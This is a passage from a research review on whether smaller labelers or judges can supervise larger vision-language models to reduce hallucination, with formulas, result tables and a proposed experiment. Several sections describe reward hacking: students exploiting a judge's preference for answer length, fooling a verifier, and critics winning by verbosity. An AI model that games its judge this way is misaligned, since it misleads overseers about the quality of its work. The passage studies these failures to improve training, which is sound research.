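A developer who wants to find a labeler's systematic errors before training a student on its labels may need more than a judging benchmark. Li and colleagues' two small judges, mentioned earlier, learned from different halves of the corrupted captions. They scored 59.7% and 60.3% on a general benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucination.

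They explain the difference with a formula for the weights w that a judge applies to the model's internal vectors. In a simplified version of the training, with a penalty λ on large weights, the best weights satisfy

w = (β/λ) · E[σ(−β w·d) d]

where d is the difference between the vectors for the true caption and the corrupted one, and β is a constant. The weights are thus an average of these differences, in which pairs that the judge still ranks wrongly count for more. Whatever tends to distinguish the two captions in the training pairs becomes part of the score, whether or not it has anything to do with truth.

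Answer length is one such feature. In one category of a judging benchmark, the result depends mainly on whether a judge favors longer or shorter answers. The 2B judge chose correctly in 99.8% of these cases and the 8B judge in 18.7%, although both had learned from the same kind of captions. A student could probably raise its score from either judge just by changing the length of its answers.

These flaws exist before any student has trained against the judge. In eight tests where the judges chose among finished answers, their accuracy on the benchmark did not predict how much they helped. Li and colleagues recommend testing a judge on answers from the student it is meant to improve.

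### Whether milder training avoids the problem

Defenders of small labelers can reply that most of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning, while most methods for reducing hallucination use a few rounds of DPO. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily need more labels to cause harm. In Wang's experiments, the 1.5B Qwen judge was accepting most of the 0.5B student's wrong solutions after about 20 steps, or 1,280 solutions, whereas RLAIF-V used 16,000 instructions. The difference is that the student in reinforcement learning writes new answers at every step, while the answers within a round of DPO are fixed. A student that writes new answers can happen upon a way to fool the judge, earn a reward for it and build on it at once.

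The results of RLAIF-V are consistent with this reply. After four rounds of training, people still found far fewer hallucinations in the students' answers than before. But the labeler could not detect omissions, and Lee found that the trained student named fewer kinds of object, so even mild training may lead a student to exploit what the labeler misses. Asking for comparisons instead of scores doesn't remove the risk. In Kenton and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the student exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it rated one at a time.

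Another reply is that researchers can collect new labels each round, as RLAIF-V does, so that the labels cover the student's current errors. New labels correct for changes in the student but not for errors the labeler makes every time. The labeler may also have to learn from the student's new mistakes. Li and colleagues retrained a judge on the student's own answers using only 3,462 pairs, but the labels came from automatic checks against known objects and answers, and most images don't come with that information.

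A critic can also help the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained their student to criticize solutions as well as write them, and showed the criticism to the judge. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with true rewards, and it no longer collapsed after the peak. They had to limit the critic to 150 words because otherwise it learned to win by writing at length.

### Giving uncertain labels less weight

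The DPO loss treats every label as equally certain. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, change this by multiplying the loss for each pair by the labeler's confidence

C = 2 · (σ(s⁺ − s⁻) − 0.5)

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the labeler's scores for the preferred and rejected answers. If the scores differ by 0.2, C is about 0.1 and the pair hardly affects the student. If they differ by 3, C is about 0.9.

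Their labelers are much smaller than their students. A model with 125 million parameters labeled answers for one with 1.3 billion, and a model with 0.5 billion labeled them for one with 7 billion. Each labeler first learned from human preferences on part of the data. In a preliminary test without the weights, students trained on only the 30% of labels with the highest confidence outperformed students trained on human labels for all the same pairs. With the weights, the method needed human preferences for only 20% of the data to outperform ordinary DPO on human preferences for all of it.

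This is encouraging for small labelers, but the experiments use only text and measure helpfulness and harmlessness, not hallucination. Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment once and scored the results with another reward model, which could share some of the labeler's preferences.

Confidence weighting also addresses only the errors the labeler is unsure about. It would do little about a labeler that confidently accepts a fork beside every plate of food, and a student can exploit confident errors like this most easily. The weights favor pairs that are easy to judge, and a student may learn less from these, as Qiu and colleagues found when they used CLIP to estimate difficulty.

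## How large the gap can be before gains vanish

The five views disagree on how much worse a labeler can be than its student before gains vanish. If labels only draw out what the student already knows, gains should stay large until the labels are nearly random. If students learn and exploit a labeler's mistakes, gains could vanish or turn into losses even when most labels are right. On the other three views, a large gap in general ability does little harm if the labeler can check a claim, match a text with an image or judge an answer.

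The best test is to change only the labeler. Few researchers have done this, and most of the labelers they compared were at least as capable as the student.

### One student with four sets of labels

Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on several sets of labels. Human agreement is the share of preference pairs that human checkers accepted.

| Labels | Human agreement (%) | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination (%) | Object HalBench, false mentions (%) | AMBER accuracy (%) | AMBER F1 |
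|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 54.5 | 27.8 | 73.5 | 77.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, claim by claim | 96.7 | 20.6 | 10.4 | 80.5 | 86.0 |
| OmniLMM 12B, claim by claim | 90.0 | 33.0 | 17.5 | 75.2 | 78.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, overall scores | 66.7 | 53.1 | 26.2 | 73.5 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4V, on other models' answers | 92.3 | 37.9 | 21.0 | 72.8 | 82.6 |

The step from LLaVA-NeXT to OmniLMM is the only one that changes just the labeler. OmniLMM's recovered share is 63% for responses with a hallucination, 59% for false mentions and 6% for the AMBER F1. The gains almost vanished when LLaVA-NeXT gave overall scores, although it is nearly five times the size of the student. A large labeler can therefore fail if it is bad at the kind of judging it has to do.

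GPT-4V's labels were slightly more accurate than OmniLMM's but reduced hallucination less, probably in part because other models had written the answers. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) reports a similar effect. A 7-billion-parameter student hallucinated about half as often on AMBER and Object HalBench when the researchers brought the preference data closer to what the student would write.

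The AMBER results suggest another problem with the GPT-4V labels. The student's F1 rose while its accuracy fell slightly, which can happen if it answers "no" too often. The two figures imply that it answered "no" to about 90% of the questions, up from 52% before training, although "no" is correct for only about two thirds of them. Wang, Liao and colleagues found that training on the same GPT-4V data lowered this student's POPE score by 10.0 points, which fits this explanation because the correct answer to half of POPE's questions is "yes".

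### What random errors would predict

A simple model of labeling errors shows how fast gains should shrink as labels get worse. Let m be the difference inside σ in the DPO loss, so that the loss is −log σ(m) for a correctly labeled pair and −log σ(−m) for a mislabeled one. Their gradients are −σ(−m)∇m and σ(m)∇m. At the start of training, m is 0 and both σ terms equal ½, so the two gradients have the same size and opposite directions. If a share a of the labels is correct and the errors are random, the average gradient is

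a · (−½∇m) + (1 − a) · (½∇m) = −½(2a − 1)∇m

The strength of the training signal is therefore proportional to 2a − 1, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels chosen by coin flip. If gains were proportional to this signal, they would shrink as follows.

| Labels | 2a − 1 | Predicted share of the best gain (%) | Observed share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, claim by claim | 0.93 | 100 | 100 |
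| GPT-4V | 0.85 | 91 | 49 |
| OmniLMM, claim by claim | 0.80 | 86 | 63 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, overall scores | 0.33 | 36 | 4 |

The observed gains, measured by responses with a hallucination on Object HalBench, fall much faster than the model predicts. The model is more accurate for Yu and colleagues' rule, which ranks answers by the percentage of rejected claims. Labels from this rule had 83.3% agreement, for which the model predicts that the student will keep 71% of the gain from counting rejected claims, and the student kept 67%.

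The mismatch may arise partly because the formula describes only the first step of training. If training continues until the average loss is as low as possible, m settles at log[a/(1 − a)], which is 3.4 for LLaVA-NeXT's labels, 2.2 for OmniLMM's and 0.7 for the overall scores. This version predicts shares of 65% for OmniLMM, close to the observed 63%, and 21% for the overall scores. But it predicts only 48% for the percentage rule, which did much better. Neither version fits all the results, and there is no strong reason to expect hallucination rates to change in proportion to m.

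The agreement figures are also imprecise, since each may come from only 30 pairs. If so, the 95% confidence interval is about 73% to 98% for OmniLMM and 83% to almost 100% for LLaVA-NeXT, and the true difference could be much larger or smaller than 6.7 points.

Pairs that people judged equally good are a more serious problem. These ties count as agreement but teach the student nothing about hallucination. If A is the agreement rate and t the share of ties, then A − t of the labels are right and 1 − A are wrong, so the signal is

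(A − t) − (1 − A) = 2A − 1 − t

If a third of the pairs were ties, coin flips would agree with people on all the ties and half of the rest, or 66.7% of pairs. LLaVA-NeXT's overall scores had the same agreement rate, so they may have been no better than random, which would explain why training on them achieved almost nothing. The same share of ties would lower the prediction for OmniLMM from 86% to 78%, still above the observed 63%.

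### Errors the labeler never catches

A labeler can also produce accurate pairs while missing many hallucinations. Take again two answers that differ in one claim, true in one and false in the other. The labeler rejects a share d of false claims and a share f of true ones. It labels the pair correctly with probability d(1 − f) and wrongly with probability (1 − d)f. Otherwise the answers tie and form no pair. The signal is the difference between the two probabilities:

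d(1 − f) − (1 − d)f = d − f

Suppose two labelers each wrongly reject 5% of true claims. One detects 90% of false claims, so 99.4% of its pairs are correct and its signal is 0.85. The other detects 50%, so 95% of its pairs are correct and its signal is 0.45. Their accuracy differs by less than five points, but the second labeler's signal is only about half as large. A method like RLAIF-V can partly replace the missing pairs, but the replacements cover errors the labeler already detects.

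Vision-language models overlook many errors, at least when they check their own descriptions. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) asked LLaVA 1.5 7B and Qwen3-VL-8B whether each object the models had mentioned was in the image, one object at a time. The models gave a higher probability of "yes" to a real object than to a hallucinated one in 90% to 95% of comparisons, but they answered "yes" for 38% to 56% of their own hallucinations. The probabilities of "yes" for these hallucinations overlapped with those for real objects, so raising the threshold could not separate the two.

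These errors may be detectable. Wang and Lai trained a linear scorer on the models' internal vectors, without human labels. The scorer placed 68% to 82% of the hallucinations that the models confidently affirmed among the riskiest 35% of mentions, compared with 17% to 29% of the real objects they affirmed. A small labeler might therefore help a larger student if it misses different errors, even if it makes more errors overall. But the experiment used the models' own vectors, so it doesn't show that a separate, smaller model would catch these errors.

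It is unclear whether this is why OmniLMM's labels worked less well. OmniLMM is better than LLaVA-NeXT at identifying false claims on AMBER's yes/no questions. For that to be the reason, it would have to be worse on the student's own claims, but Yu and colleagues do not give detection rates for those.

### Similar scorers with opposite results

CLIP-DPO's comparison of scorers also shows that a labeler's size is a poor guide to its quality. Ouali and colleagues trained the student, MobileVLM-v2 1.7B, with each of four scorers. L and H denote large and huge image encoders. Classification is the student's average accuracy at naming the main object or activity in pictures from nine datasets.

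| Scorer | AMBER score | General benchmarks | Classification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 81.4 | 64.2 | 33.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 79.8 | 63.0 | 42.3 |
| SigLIP-L/16 | 85.0 | 63.2 | 43.9 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, trained on LAION-2B | 84.3 | 63.7 | 44.2 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, trained on DFN-5B | 85.3 | 63.8 | 43.7 |

The two large scorers, SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L/14, have image encoders of similar size, but SigLIP raised the AMBER score by 3.6 points and CLIP ViT-L/14 lowered it by 1.6. SigLIP did about as well as the bigger scorers. The 5.2-point gap between SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L/14 is unlikely to be noise alone, since switching to other loss functions or a larger β lowered the score by only about two points. The 1.6-point drop is less certain, because Ouali and colleagues report only one result for each scorer.

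The labels from CLIP ViT-L/14 improved classification by 8.4 points. They seem to have contained good information about the main subject of a picture but not about the details that AMBER tests. How large the gap between labeler and student can be therefore depends on what the student is supposed to learn.

The AMBER result may be poor because MobileVLM uses the same type of CLIP image encoder, so the scorer may miss the same details as the student. CSR reduced hallucination with a scorer that also used the student's type of encoder, but it combined the score with the student's own probabilities. Or the filtering may be at fault, because different scorers produce scores on different scales, and a threshold that removes bad captions with one scorer may let them through with another.

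Ouali and colleagues also tried cDPO, a version of the DPO loss that assumes a fixed share of labels is wrong, here 10%. With β at 0.3, the AMBER score was 83.1, compared with 83.3 for ordinary DPO. Allowing for random errors evidently didn't help, perhaps because the scorer's errors are not random.

### Smaller and larger judges of text

Experiments with text-only models cover a wider range of labelers. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and science problems. A verifier compared the student's final answer with a reference answer. The verifiers included a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fewer than the student, as well as GPT-OSS-120B, with 120 billion, and a rule-based program. The table shows the student's average score on several tests, which was 13.3 before training.

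| Verifier | Trained on mostly numerical answers | Trained on complex mathematical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| 1.5B model | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

When the answers were mostly numerical, training with the small verifier recovered 97% of the gain from training with GPT-OSS-120B. When the answers were harder to compare, such as matrices and piecewise functions, the small verifier left the student worse than before training. Both cases used the same labeler and student, so the size gap between them doesn't explain the difference.

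The noise model would not have predicted this failure. The small verifier agreed with people on 82.7% of 168 difficult comparisons, which would leave 65% of the full signal if its errors were random. But the student's accuracy on one mathematics competition fell from 12.5% to 0.4%. This collapse is more like the judge hacking described earlier than slow learning from noisy labels, though Aggarwal and colleagues don't say whether the student learned to fool the verifier. The 168 comparisons were chosen because two other verifiers disagreed on them, so the small verifier's agreement with people on ordinary answers may have been quite different.

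In another experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 problems without reference answers, so the judge had to determine whether a solution was right. The table gives the student's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions.

| Judge | Student's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, the student's original model | 38.8 |
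| Qwen3-1.7B, trained to judge | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to judge | 43.4 |

Aggarwal and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that a judge has to be considerably more capable than the student. A judge of the student's own size produced 44% of the best gain, while Llama 3.1 8B, almost five times the student's size, produced hardly any. The advantage of a stronger judge was clearer when they trained the judges, which improved the 32B judge's accuracy by about 10 points but barely changed the 1.7B judge's.

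Even the judge of equal size had an advantage over its student, because it reasoned at length before giving a score, while the student wrote its solutions during training without that reasoning. A labeler can thus make up for some lack of ability by using more computation on each answer. None of the judges was smaller than the student, so this experiment can't show how much smaller a judge can be before the gains vanish.

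The student's accuracy also depended on whose solutions the judge was trained on. With the 32B judge, it reached 43.4% when the judge was trained on the student's own solutions, but only 41.1% with Llama's and 40.4% with Qwen3-8B's. The last two figures are below the 41.9% achieved without judge training, although each judge had become more accurate on solutions from the model it learned from. A labeler's accuracy on one model's answers is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work with another student.

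*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) covers text labelers smaller than the student. A 7-billion-parameter student improved more with a labeler of its own size than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter student with a 3-billion-parameter labeler also improved more than a 3-billion-parameter student with a 1.5-billion-parameter labeler. The researchers attribute this second difference to the larger student's better use of weak signals, but its larger labeler could also explain it.

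The cleanest comparison of vision-language labelers by size uses an image generator as the student. *PromptEcho* (2026) trained the generator Z-Image with rewards from Qwen3-VL at either 8 or 32 billion parameters, keeping the training data and settings the same. In head-to-head comparisons with the original generator, the trained one had a net advantage of 18.3 percentage points with the 8B labeler and 26.8 with the 32B labeler, so the smaller labeler recovered 68% of the larger one's gain. The larger labeler also led to better results on three of four public benchmarks. This shows a gradual loss as the labeler shrinks, but an image generator doesn't describe pictures, so we can't directly compare its capability with the labeler's.

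### Whether a labeler can be too strong

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* that a gap in the other direction can also cause problems, because a much stronger teacher describes details its student cannot make out. The student can reproduce them only by guessing what usually appears in similar scenes, so it learns "to guess rather than to see".

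Fine-tuning LLaVA 1.5 7B on 10,000 image descriptions written by Qwen3-VL-8B raised the share of LLaVA's AMBER descriptions that contained a hallucination from 31.2% to 62.7%. Fine-tuning it on the same number of its own descriptions left the rate almost unchanged, at 30.6%. Qwen's descriptions also lowered LLaVA's POPE score below its original 85.9, and adding more of them lowered it further, even though Qwen scored 88.9.

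Much of the increase on AMBER probably came from longer descriptions, since the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image rose only from 7.6% to 9.2%. If errors were independent, these figures would correspond to about five objects per description before training and ten after. But longer descriptions can't explain the lower POPE score, because POPE contains only yes/no questions.

The experiment tested imitation, not preference labels. A labeler that only compares the student's own answers doesn't give it new details to copy. Such a labeler could still encourage guessing. Suppose a student can't make out a computer mouse beside a laptop but mentions one because laptops often have one nearby. A strong labeler that sees the mouse will prefer this answer to one that omits the mouse, which rewards a lucky guess. A weaker labeler that can't see the mouse either might reject the claim.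 A labeler that shares the student's limitations might therefore sometimes be better, but in the RLAIF-V comparison the stronger labeler did better on every measure.

Chen and colleagues instead propose having the student check its own sentences for objects that are not in the image. On its own, this check lowered the share of Object HalBench responses with a hallucination only from 49.0% to 45.6%. A reward based mainly on the known objects in each picture lowered it to 44.0%, and the two together lowered it to 32.0%. The student's judgments therefore helped little unless they were combined with more reliable information. Han and colleagues had much more success with self-labeling, perhaps because they asked about one object at a time instead of a whole sentence.

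### An experiment to find the threshold

No published study seems to have trained one large vision-language model with a series of less capable labelers, so no threshold is known. The 72-billion-parameter student discussed earlier had a recovered share of 38% to 96%, depending on the test, but it had only one smaller labeler, so its results can't show where gains begin to disappear.

An experiment could use Qwen3-VL 32B as the student and the 2B, 4B, 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL as labelers. The student would write all the answers, and every labeler would judge the same pairs. If each labeler selected its own pairs instead, as in RLAIF-V, the training data would change along with the labels. Both versions are worth running because comparing them would show how much the student loses when a labeler misses errors and forms no pair.

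People would need to check several hundred of the pairs and record ties separately. The standard error of a 90% accuracy rate falls from 5.5 points with 30 pairs to 1.3 points with 500. They should also check individual claims to measure how many hallucinations each labeler detects and how many true claims it rejects.

To separate the effects of random and systematic errors, the researchers could take the human labels for a larger set of pairs and randomly flip some until their accuracy matches a small labeler's. Training a student on these labels would show how well it learns at that accuracy when the errors are random. If a student trained on the small labeler's own labels did worse, the difference would be due to the labeler repeating the same kinds of mistake. Training a student on entirely random labels would again show how much it improves without any judgment in the labels.

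The experiment should also separate a labeler's size from its skill at judging. It could test each labeler both with and without training on human preferences, which Afzali and colleagues used to train their text-only labelers. One of their subsets had 34,000 pairs. That many would cost about $10,000 at the price Sun and colleagues paid, though a smaller set might be enough.

The judge-hacking experiments left open whether the labeler's accuracy or its distance from the student matters more. Testing a second student, such as Qwen3-VL 8B, would help settle this. If the 4B labeler judged both students' answers equally well but helped only the 8B student, the gap itself would matter. If it helped both, or helped the larger student less only because it judged that student's answers less accurately, label accuracy would matter more.

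The tests would have to be much larger than usual because current models hallucinate less than LLaVA 1.5. The standard error at a hallucination rate near 12% is 1.9 points with 300 descriptions and 0.6 with 3,000. Each combination would also need several training runs, and researchers would have to measure how many real objects the student still mentions.

The threshold would be the weakest labeler whose labels still reduce hallucination more than random labels do, without making the descriptions less complete. It should be estimated separately for objects, attributes and relations. Aggarwal and colleagues' 1.5B verifier was almost as good as a 120B one for numerical answers but harmful for complex ones. A small vision-language labeler could likewise be good enough to identify a missing fork but too weak to judge the position of a hand.

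## Whether students surpass their labelers on held-out tests

A student can learn a lot from a labeler and still perform worse than the labeler. Few researchers report the labeler's scores beside the student's, so it's hard to tell how often students surpass their labelers.

### Four scores on one test

A student that outscores its labeler after training may have already outscored it before training. On MMHal-Bench, the 72-billion-parameter student trained with the LLaVA-RLHF reward model led the LLaVA-RLHF chat model by 1.59 points before training and 1.65 points after. On HallusionBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B led its labeler, Qwen2-VL-7B, by 4.7 points before training and 5.7 points after.

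A useful comparison needs four scores on the same test:

- the labeler's score
- the student's score before training
- the student's score after training
- the score of a copy of the student trained on the best available labels

The first two show which model was ahead at the start, and the third shows whether that changed. The fourth helps explain why a student stays behind. If the student improves more with better labels, the original labels were limiting it. If it doesn't, the limit is probably the student itself. When the labeler is weaker at the task, the student is already ahead, so the question is how much it gains and how that compares with its gain from the best labels.

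All four scores exist for the experiment in which Yu and colleagues used OmniLMM 12B to label LLaVA 1.5 7B's answers. The best available labels in that experiment came from LLaVA-NeXT 34B.

| Test | Labeler (OmniLMM) | Student before | Student after | Student with LLaVA-NeXT's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination (%) | 19.4 | 54.5 | 33.0 | 20.6 |
| Object HalBench, false mentions (%) | 10.9 | 27.8 | 17.5 | 10.4 |
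| AMBER accuracy (%) | 86.5 | 73.5 | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| AMBER F1 | 89.5 | 77.7 | 78.2 | 86.0 |

The student started behind OmniLMM and stayed behind on every measure. Training on LLaVA-NeXT's labels brought it close to OmniLMM's level on Object HalBench, so the labels were the main limit there. On AMBER, its accuracy was still 6 points below OmniLMM's even with these better labels. The student did not overtake LLaVA-NeXT in this experiment either, because LLaVA-NeXT hallucinates in only 12.6% of its Object HalBench responses.

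### RLAIF-V 7B and its 34-billion-parameter labeler

In the main RLAIF-V experiment, LLaVA 1.5 7B trained for four rounds on labels from LLaVA-NeXT to produce RLAIF-V 7B. Yu and colleagues conclude that RLAIF-V 7B surpasses its labeler on Object HalBench. Because the labeler is larger than the student, the experiment tests whether a student can surpass its labeler, but not whether a smaller model can supervise a larger one.

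One of the tests is RefoMB, which Yu and colleagues built themselves. GPT-4 compares each answer with GPT-4V's answer to the same question, using a written description of the image (706 words on average). It judges which answer is more trustworthy, meaning that it has fewer hallucinations, and which is better overall. People agreed with 96 of 100 verdicts.

The table compares the student with its labeler on seven measures. A positive lead means the student did better, even on tests where lower scores are better. The 95% intervals are rough and are based only on the scores and the number of items.

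| Test | Items | Labeler | Student before | Student after | Student's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination (%) | 300 | 12.6 | 54.5 | 10.5 | 2.1 (−3.0 to 7.2) |
| MHumanEval, responses with a hallucination (%) | 146 | 53.4 | 67.1 | 44.5 | 8.9 (−2.5 to 20.3) |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination (%) | 96 | 34.4 | 63.5 | 32.3 | 2.1 (−11.2 to 15.4) |
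| RefoMB, trustworthiness wins (%) | 99 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 47.2 | 2.8 (−11.1 to 16.7) |
| RefoMB, overall wins (%) | 99 | 35.4 | 16.2 | 22.5 | −12.9 (−25.4 to −0.4) |
| AMBER accuracy (%) | 14,216 | 81.4 | 73.5 | 76.8 | −4.6 (−5.5 to −3.7) |
| MMStar (%) | 1,500 | 51.6 | 33.3 | 35.4 | −16.2 (−19.7 to −12.7) |

If the two models have rates p and q on a test with n items, the standard error of the difference is

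√[ (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n ]

and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. On MHumanEval, people found hallucinations in 78 of the labeler's 146 responses and 65 of the student's. The standard error is 5.8 points, so a lead of 8.9 points could be chance. The calculation for Object HalBench assumes one response per image.

Chance could explain all four of the student's leads, but not its deficits on AMBER and MMStar. AMBER has about 14 questions per image, and a model's answers about the same image are not independent, but the interval would still lie below zero if each image counted as a single question. The student's deficit in overall RefoMB wins is only just too large for chance to explain.

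The student clearly improved, but its lead over the labeler is uncertain. Its hallucination rate on MHumanEval fell by 22.6 points, with an interval of about 11 points either way. The student leads the labeler on all four measures, which is some evidence that it now hallucinates less than the labeler in free text. But the four measures are not independent, because MHumanEval takes all its items from Object HalBench and MMHal-Bench. The student also has a lower average rating than the labeler on MMHal-Bench (2.95 against 3.31), even though slightly fewer of its answers count as hallucinated.

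Both models answered the same questions, so an item-by-item comparison could be more precise, but Yu and colleagues report only the totals. The lead on MHumanEval would be statistically significant if exactly one of the two models hallucinated on no more than about 44 items.

These intervals also leave out differences between training runs. In smaller experiments with the same student and labeler, the student's rates on Object HalBench were 10.1%, 13.3% and 20.6%. Only the first is lower than the labeler's 12.6%.

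The student clearly beats its labeler when it can choose among its own answers. Yu and colleagues sampled 32 answers from RLAIF-V 7B and kept the one to which the trained student itself assigned the highest reward. This lowered its hallucination rate to 6.8% on Object HalBench and 39.7% on MHumanEval. Both leads over the labeler are larger than chance would explain, but the labeler wrote only one answer to each question, so the comparison favors the student.

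OmniLMM's training on its own labels is better evidence for developers who have no stronger labeler. The labeler is the student before training, so any improvement means the student has surpassed its labeler. OmniLMM's hallucination rate on MHumanEval fell from 52.7% to 35.6%, a drop of 17.1 points (interval about 6 to 28). A student can therefore hallucinate less than the model that labeled its answers, at least when the two start out equal.

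### Describing with care and seeing better

RLAIF-V 7B outperforms its labeler, if at all, on tests that score free-form answers by their errors. It does worse on tests with fixed questions and on those where GPT-4 also judges helpfulness. A model can leave whatever it is unsure about out of a free-form answer, but it can't do that with a yes/no question. The training may therefore have made the student more careful without making it better at recognizing what is in the image.

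The AMBER results support this explanation. "No" is the right answer to about two thirds of the questions, so a model's accuracy and F1 together determine how many false statements it rejects and how many true ones it accepts. These two shares can be combined into d′, a measure from signal detection theory that separates the ability to tell true from false from a general readiness to say "no":

d′ = z(share of false statements rejected) + z(share of true statements accepted)

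The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that guesses has a d′ of 0, however often it says "no".

| Model | False statements rejected (%) | True statements accepted (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B before training | 70 | 81 | 1.4 |
| RLAIF-V 7B | 95 | 40 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, its labeler | 82 | 80 | 1.8 |
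| OmniLMM 12B before training | 87 | 86 | 2.2 |
| OmniLMM 12B after training | 90 | 84 | 2.3 |

By this estimate, RLAIF-V 7B was no better than LLaVA 1.5 at distinguishing true statements from false ones, but it rejected far more of both. Its labeler was better at distinguishing them. OmniLMM's response pattern changed much less, perhaps because it made fewer errors to begin with. The estimate is rough because it combines question types with different proportions of "no" answers.

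Results by category on RefoMB also fit this explanation, although the categories are small. The student's largest lead in trustworthiness was on 24 questions about visible details, where it won 68.2% of comparisons with GPT-4V and its labeler won 50.0%. On the other 75 questions combined, the student was slightly behind its labeler. It scored lower on reading text (26.1% against 36.4%, 11 questions) and on relations between parts of the image (42.0% against 46.4%, 14 questions), but with so few questions, neither difference means much alone.

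For descriptions, F1 can combine the accuracy of the objects a model names with the share of real objects it covers. Lee found that RLAIF-V training raised F1 on 500 COCO images only from 76.9 to 78.7, although the share of false mentions fell from 14.4% to 3.4%. On AMBER's images, a similar measure rose from 65.2 to 65.5. The student also left out more real objects, which offset most of its gain in accuracy. The same was true of three other preference-trained versions of LLaVA 1.5 7B, whose F1 on the COCO images was between 75.7 and 77.3.

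Lee's comparison at equal recall shows that caution doesn't account for the whole improvement. The student may also have learned to use visual information more consistently while writing a long description, as the elicitation view predicts. That would improve its descriptions without improving its answers to direct questions.

Changing only how a model turns its internal vectors into words can let it outperform a model with better vision. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with POPEv2, which has 500 COCO photographs and a copy of each with one object hidden under a black patch. The model has to say whether the object is there. LLaVA 1.5 7B correctly answered "no" for 49.0% of the altered images, compared with 65.8% for LLaVA-NeXT 13B, which processes images at higher resolution.

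Li, Zhou and colleagues then retrained only the last layer of LLaVA 1.5, which selects the next word, to make phrases with invented objects less probable. The share rose to 84.2%. The model's overall accuracy, which includes the unaltered photographs, rose from 72.2% to about 83%, slightly above LLaVA-NeXT 13B's 80.1%. The method used captions and object labels from the training data instead of a labeler, and it did not change any part of the model that processes the image.

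The student's large deficit on MMStar may also be due to its language model, which is much smaller than its labeler's. Some MMStar questions require knowledge or reasoning, which labels about hallucination are unlikely to teach.

### CLIP-DPO and its scorer

CLIP-DPO is a better test of what a small labeler can pass on, because its scorer is much smaller than most of the students. The scorer can name the main object in a picture by choosing from a list of categories. Ouali and colleagues tested their students on nine sets of such pictures, none of which is named as a source of the training images.

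The student wrote a free-form description of the main object. SigLIP's text encoder then compared this description with every category name, and the closest name counted as the student's answer. Ouali and colleagues chose SigLIP so that the labeler, a CLIP model, would not also grade the student.

LLaVA 1.5 7B's reported average accuracy rose from 40.0% to 47.4%, but the nine scores for the untrained model actually average 41.5%, so the gain was about 6 points instead of 7. The reported averages for the untrained 1.7B and 3B MobileVLM models are also nearly 2 points too low. The gains are still considerable, and the largest was for MobileVLM-v2 7B, which rose from 41.6% to 54.5%. HA-DPO hardly changed LLaVA 1.5's accuracy, which suggests that the improvement came from CLIP's labels and not from preference training in general.

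Apple, which built the scorer, gives its accuracy on eight of the nine datasets.

| Dataset | Scorer (%) | LLaVA 1.5 7B before (%) | LLaVA 1.5 7B after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 95.8 | 23.2 | 30.1 |
| Oxford Pets | 96.6 | 34.0 | 44.8 |
| Oxford Flowers | 90.0 | 7.3 | 16.3 |
| ImageNet | 83.4 | 37.9 | 42.2 |
| Food-101 | 95.7 | 45.3 | 53.9 |
| EuroSAT, satellite images | 65.5 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
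| Caltech-101 | 95.5 | 82.7 | 84.8 |
| SUN397, scenes | 76.9 | 43.1 | 48.8 |
| Average | 87.4 | 40.4 | 46.6 |

The student improved on all eight datasets but closed only 13% of the average gap to its labeler. MobileVLM-v2 7B closed 29%. Some of the remaining gap comes from the test, because the scorer chose from a list of names, while the students had no list and might write "a white dog" when the right answer was a particular breed.

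The missing list of class names explains only part of the difference. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) gave LLaVA 1.5 7B the names of all 102 kinds of flower in Oxford Flowers, and it identified only 10.2% of the pictures correctly. The CLIP model that serves as its image encoder scored 76.0%. On ImageNet, the gap between the models was 46 percentage points with 100 names to choose from and 6 points with two names.

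The same work provides a close substitute for the missing fourth score. When Zhang and colleagues used correct category names to train only the network that connects LLaVA 1.5's image encoder to its language model, the model reached 85.7% on ImageNet and 97.6% on Oxford Flowers. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table because an answer counted as correct only if it contained the exact name. Still, they show that the student's image encoder was good enough for it to come close to its labeler or even surpass it, but the student had not learned to produce the right names.

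Preference pairs are a slow way to teach a student new names. A pair can only make one of its captions more probable, so the student can't learn a flower's name from it if neither caption contains that name. Zhang and colleagues found that models were more accurate on categories that appeared more often in their training data. CLIP-DPO may have helped mainly by favoring captions with specific names, teaching the student to use names it already knew.

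### What a sound held-out test needs

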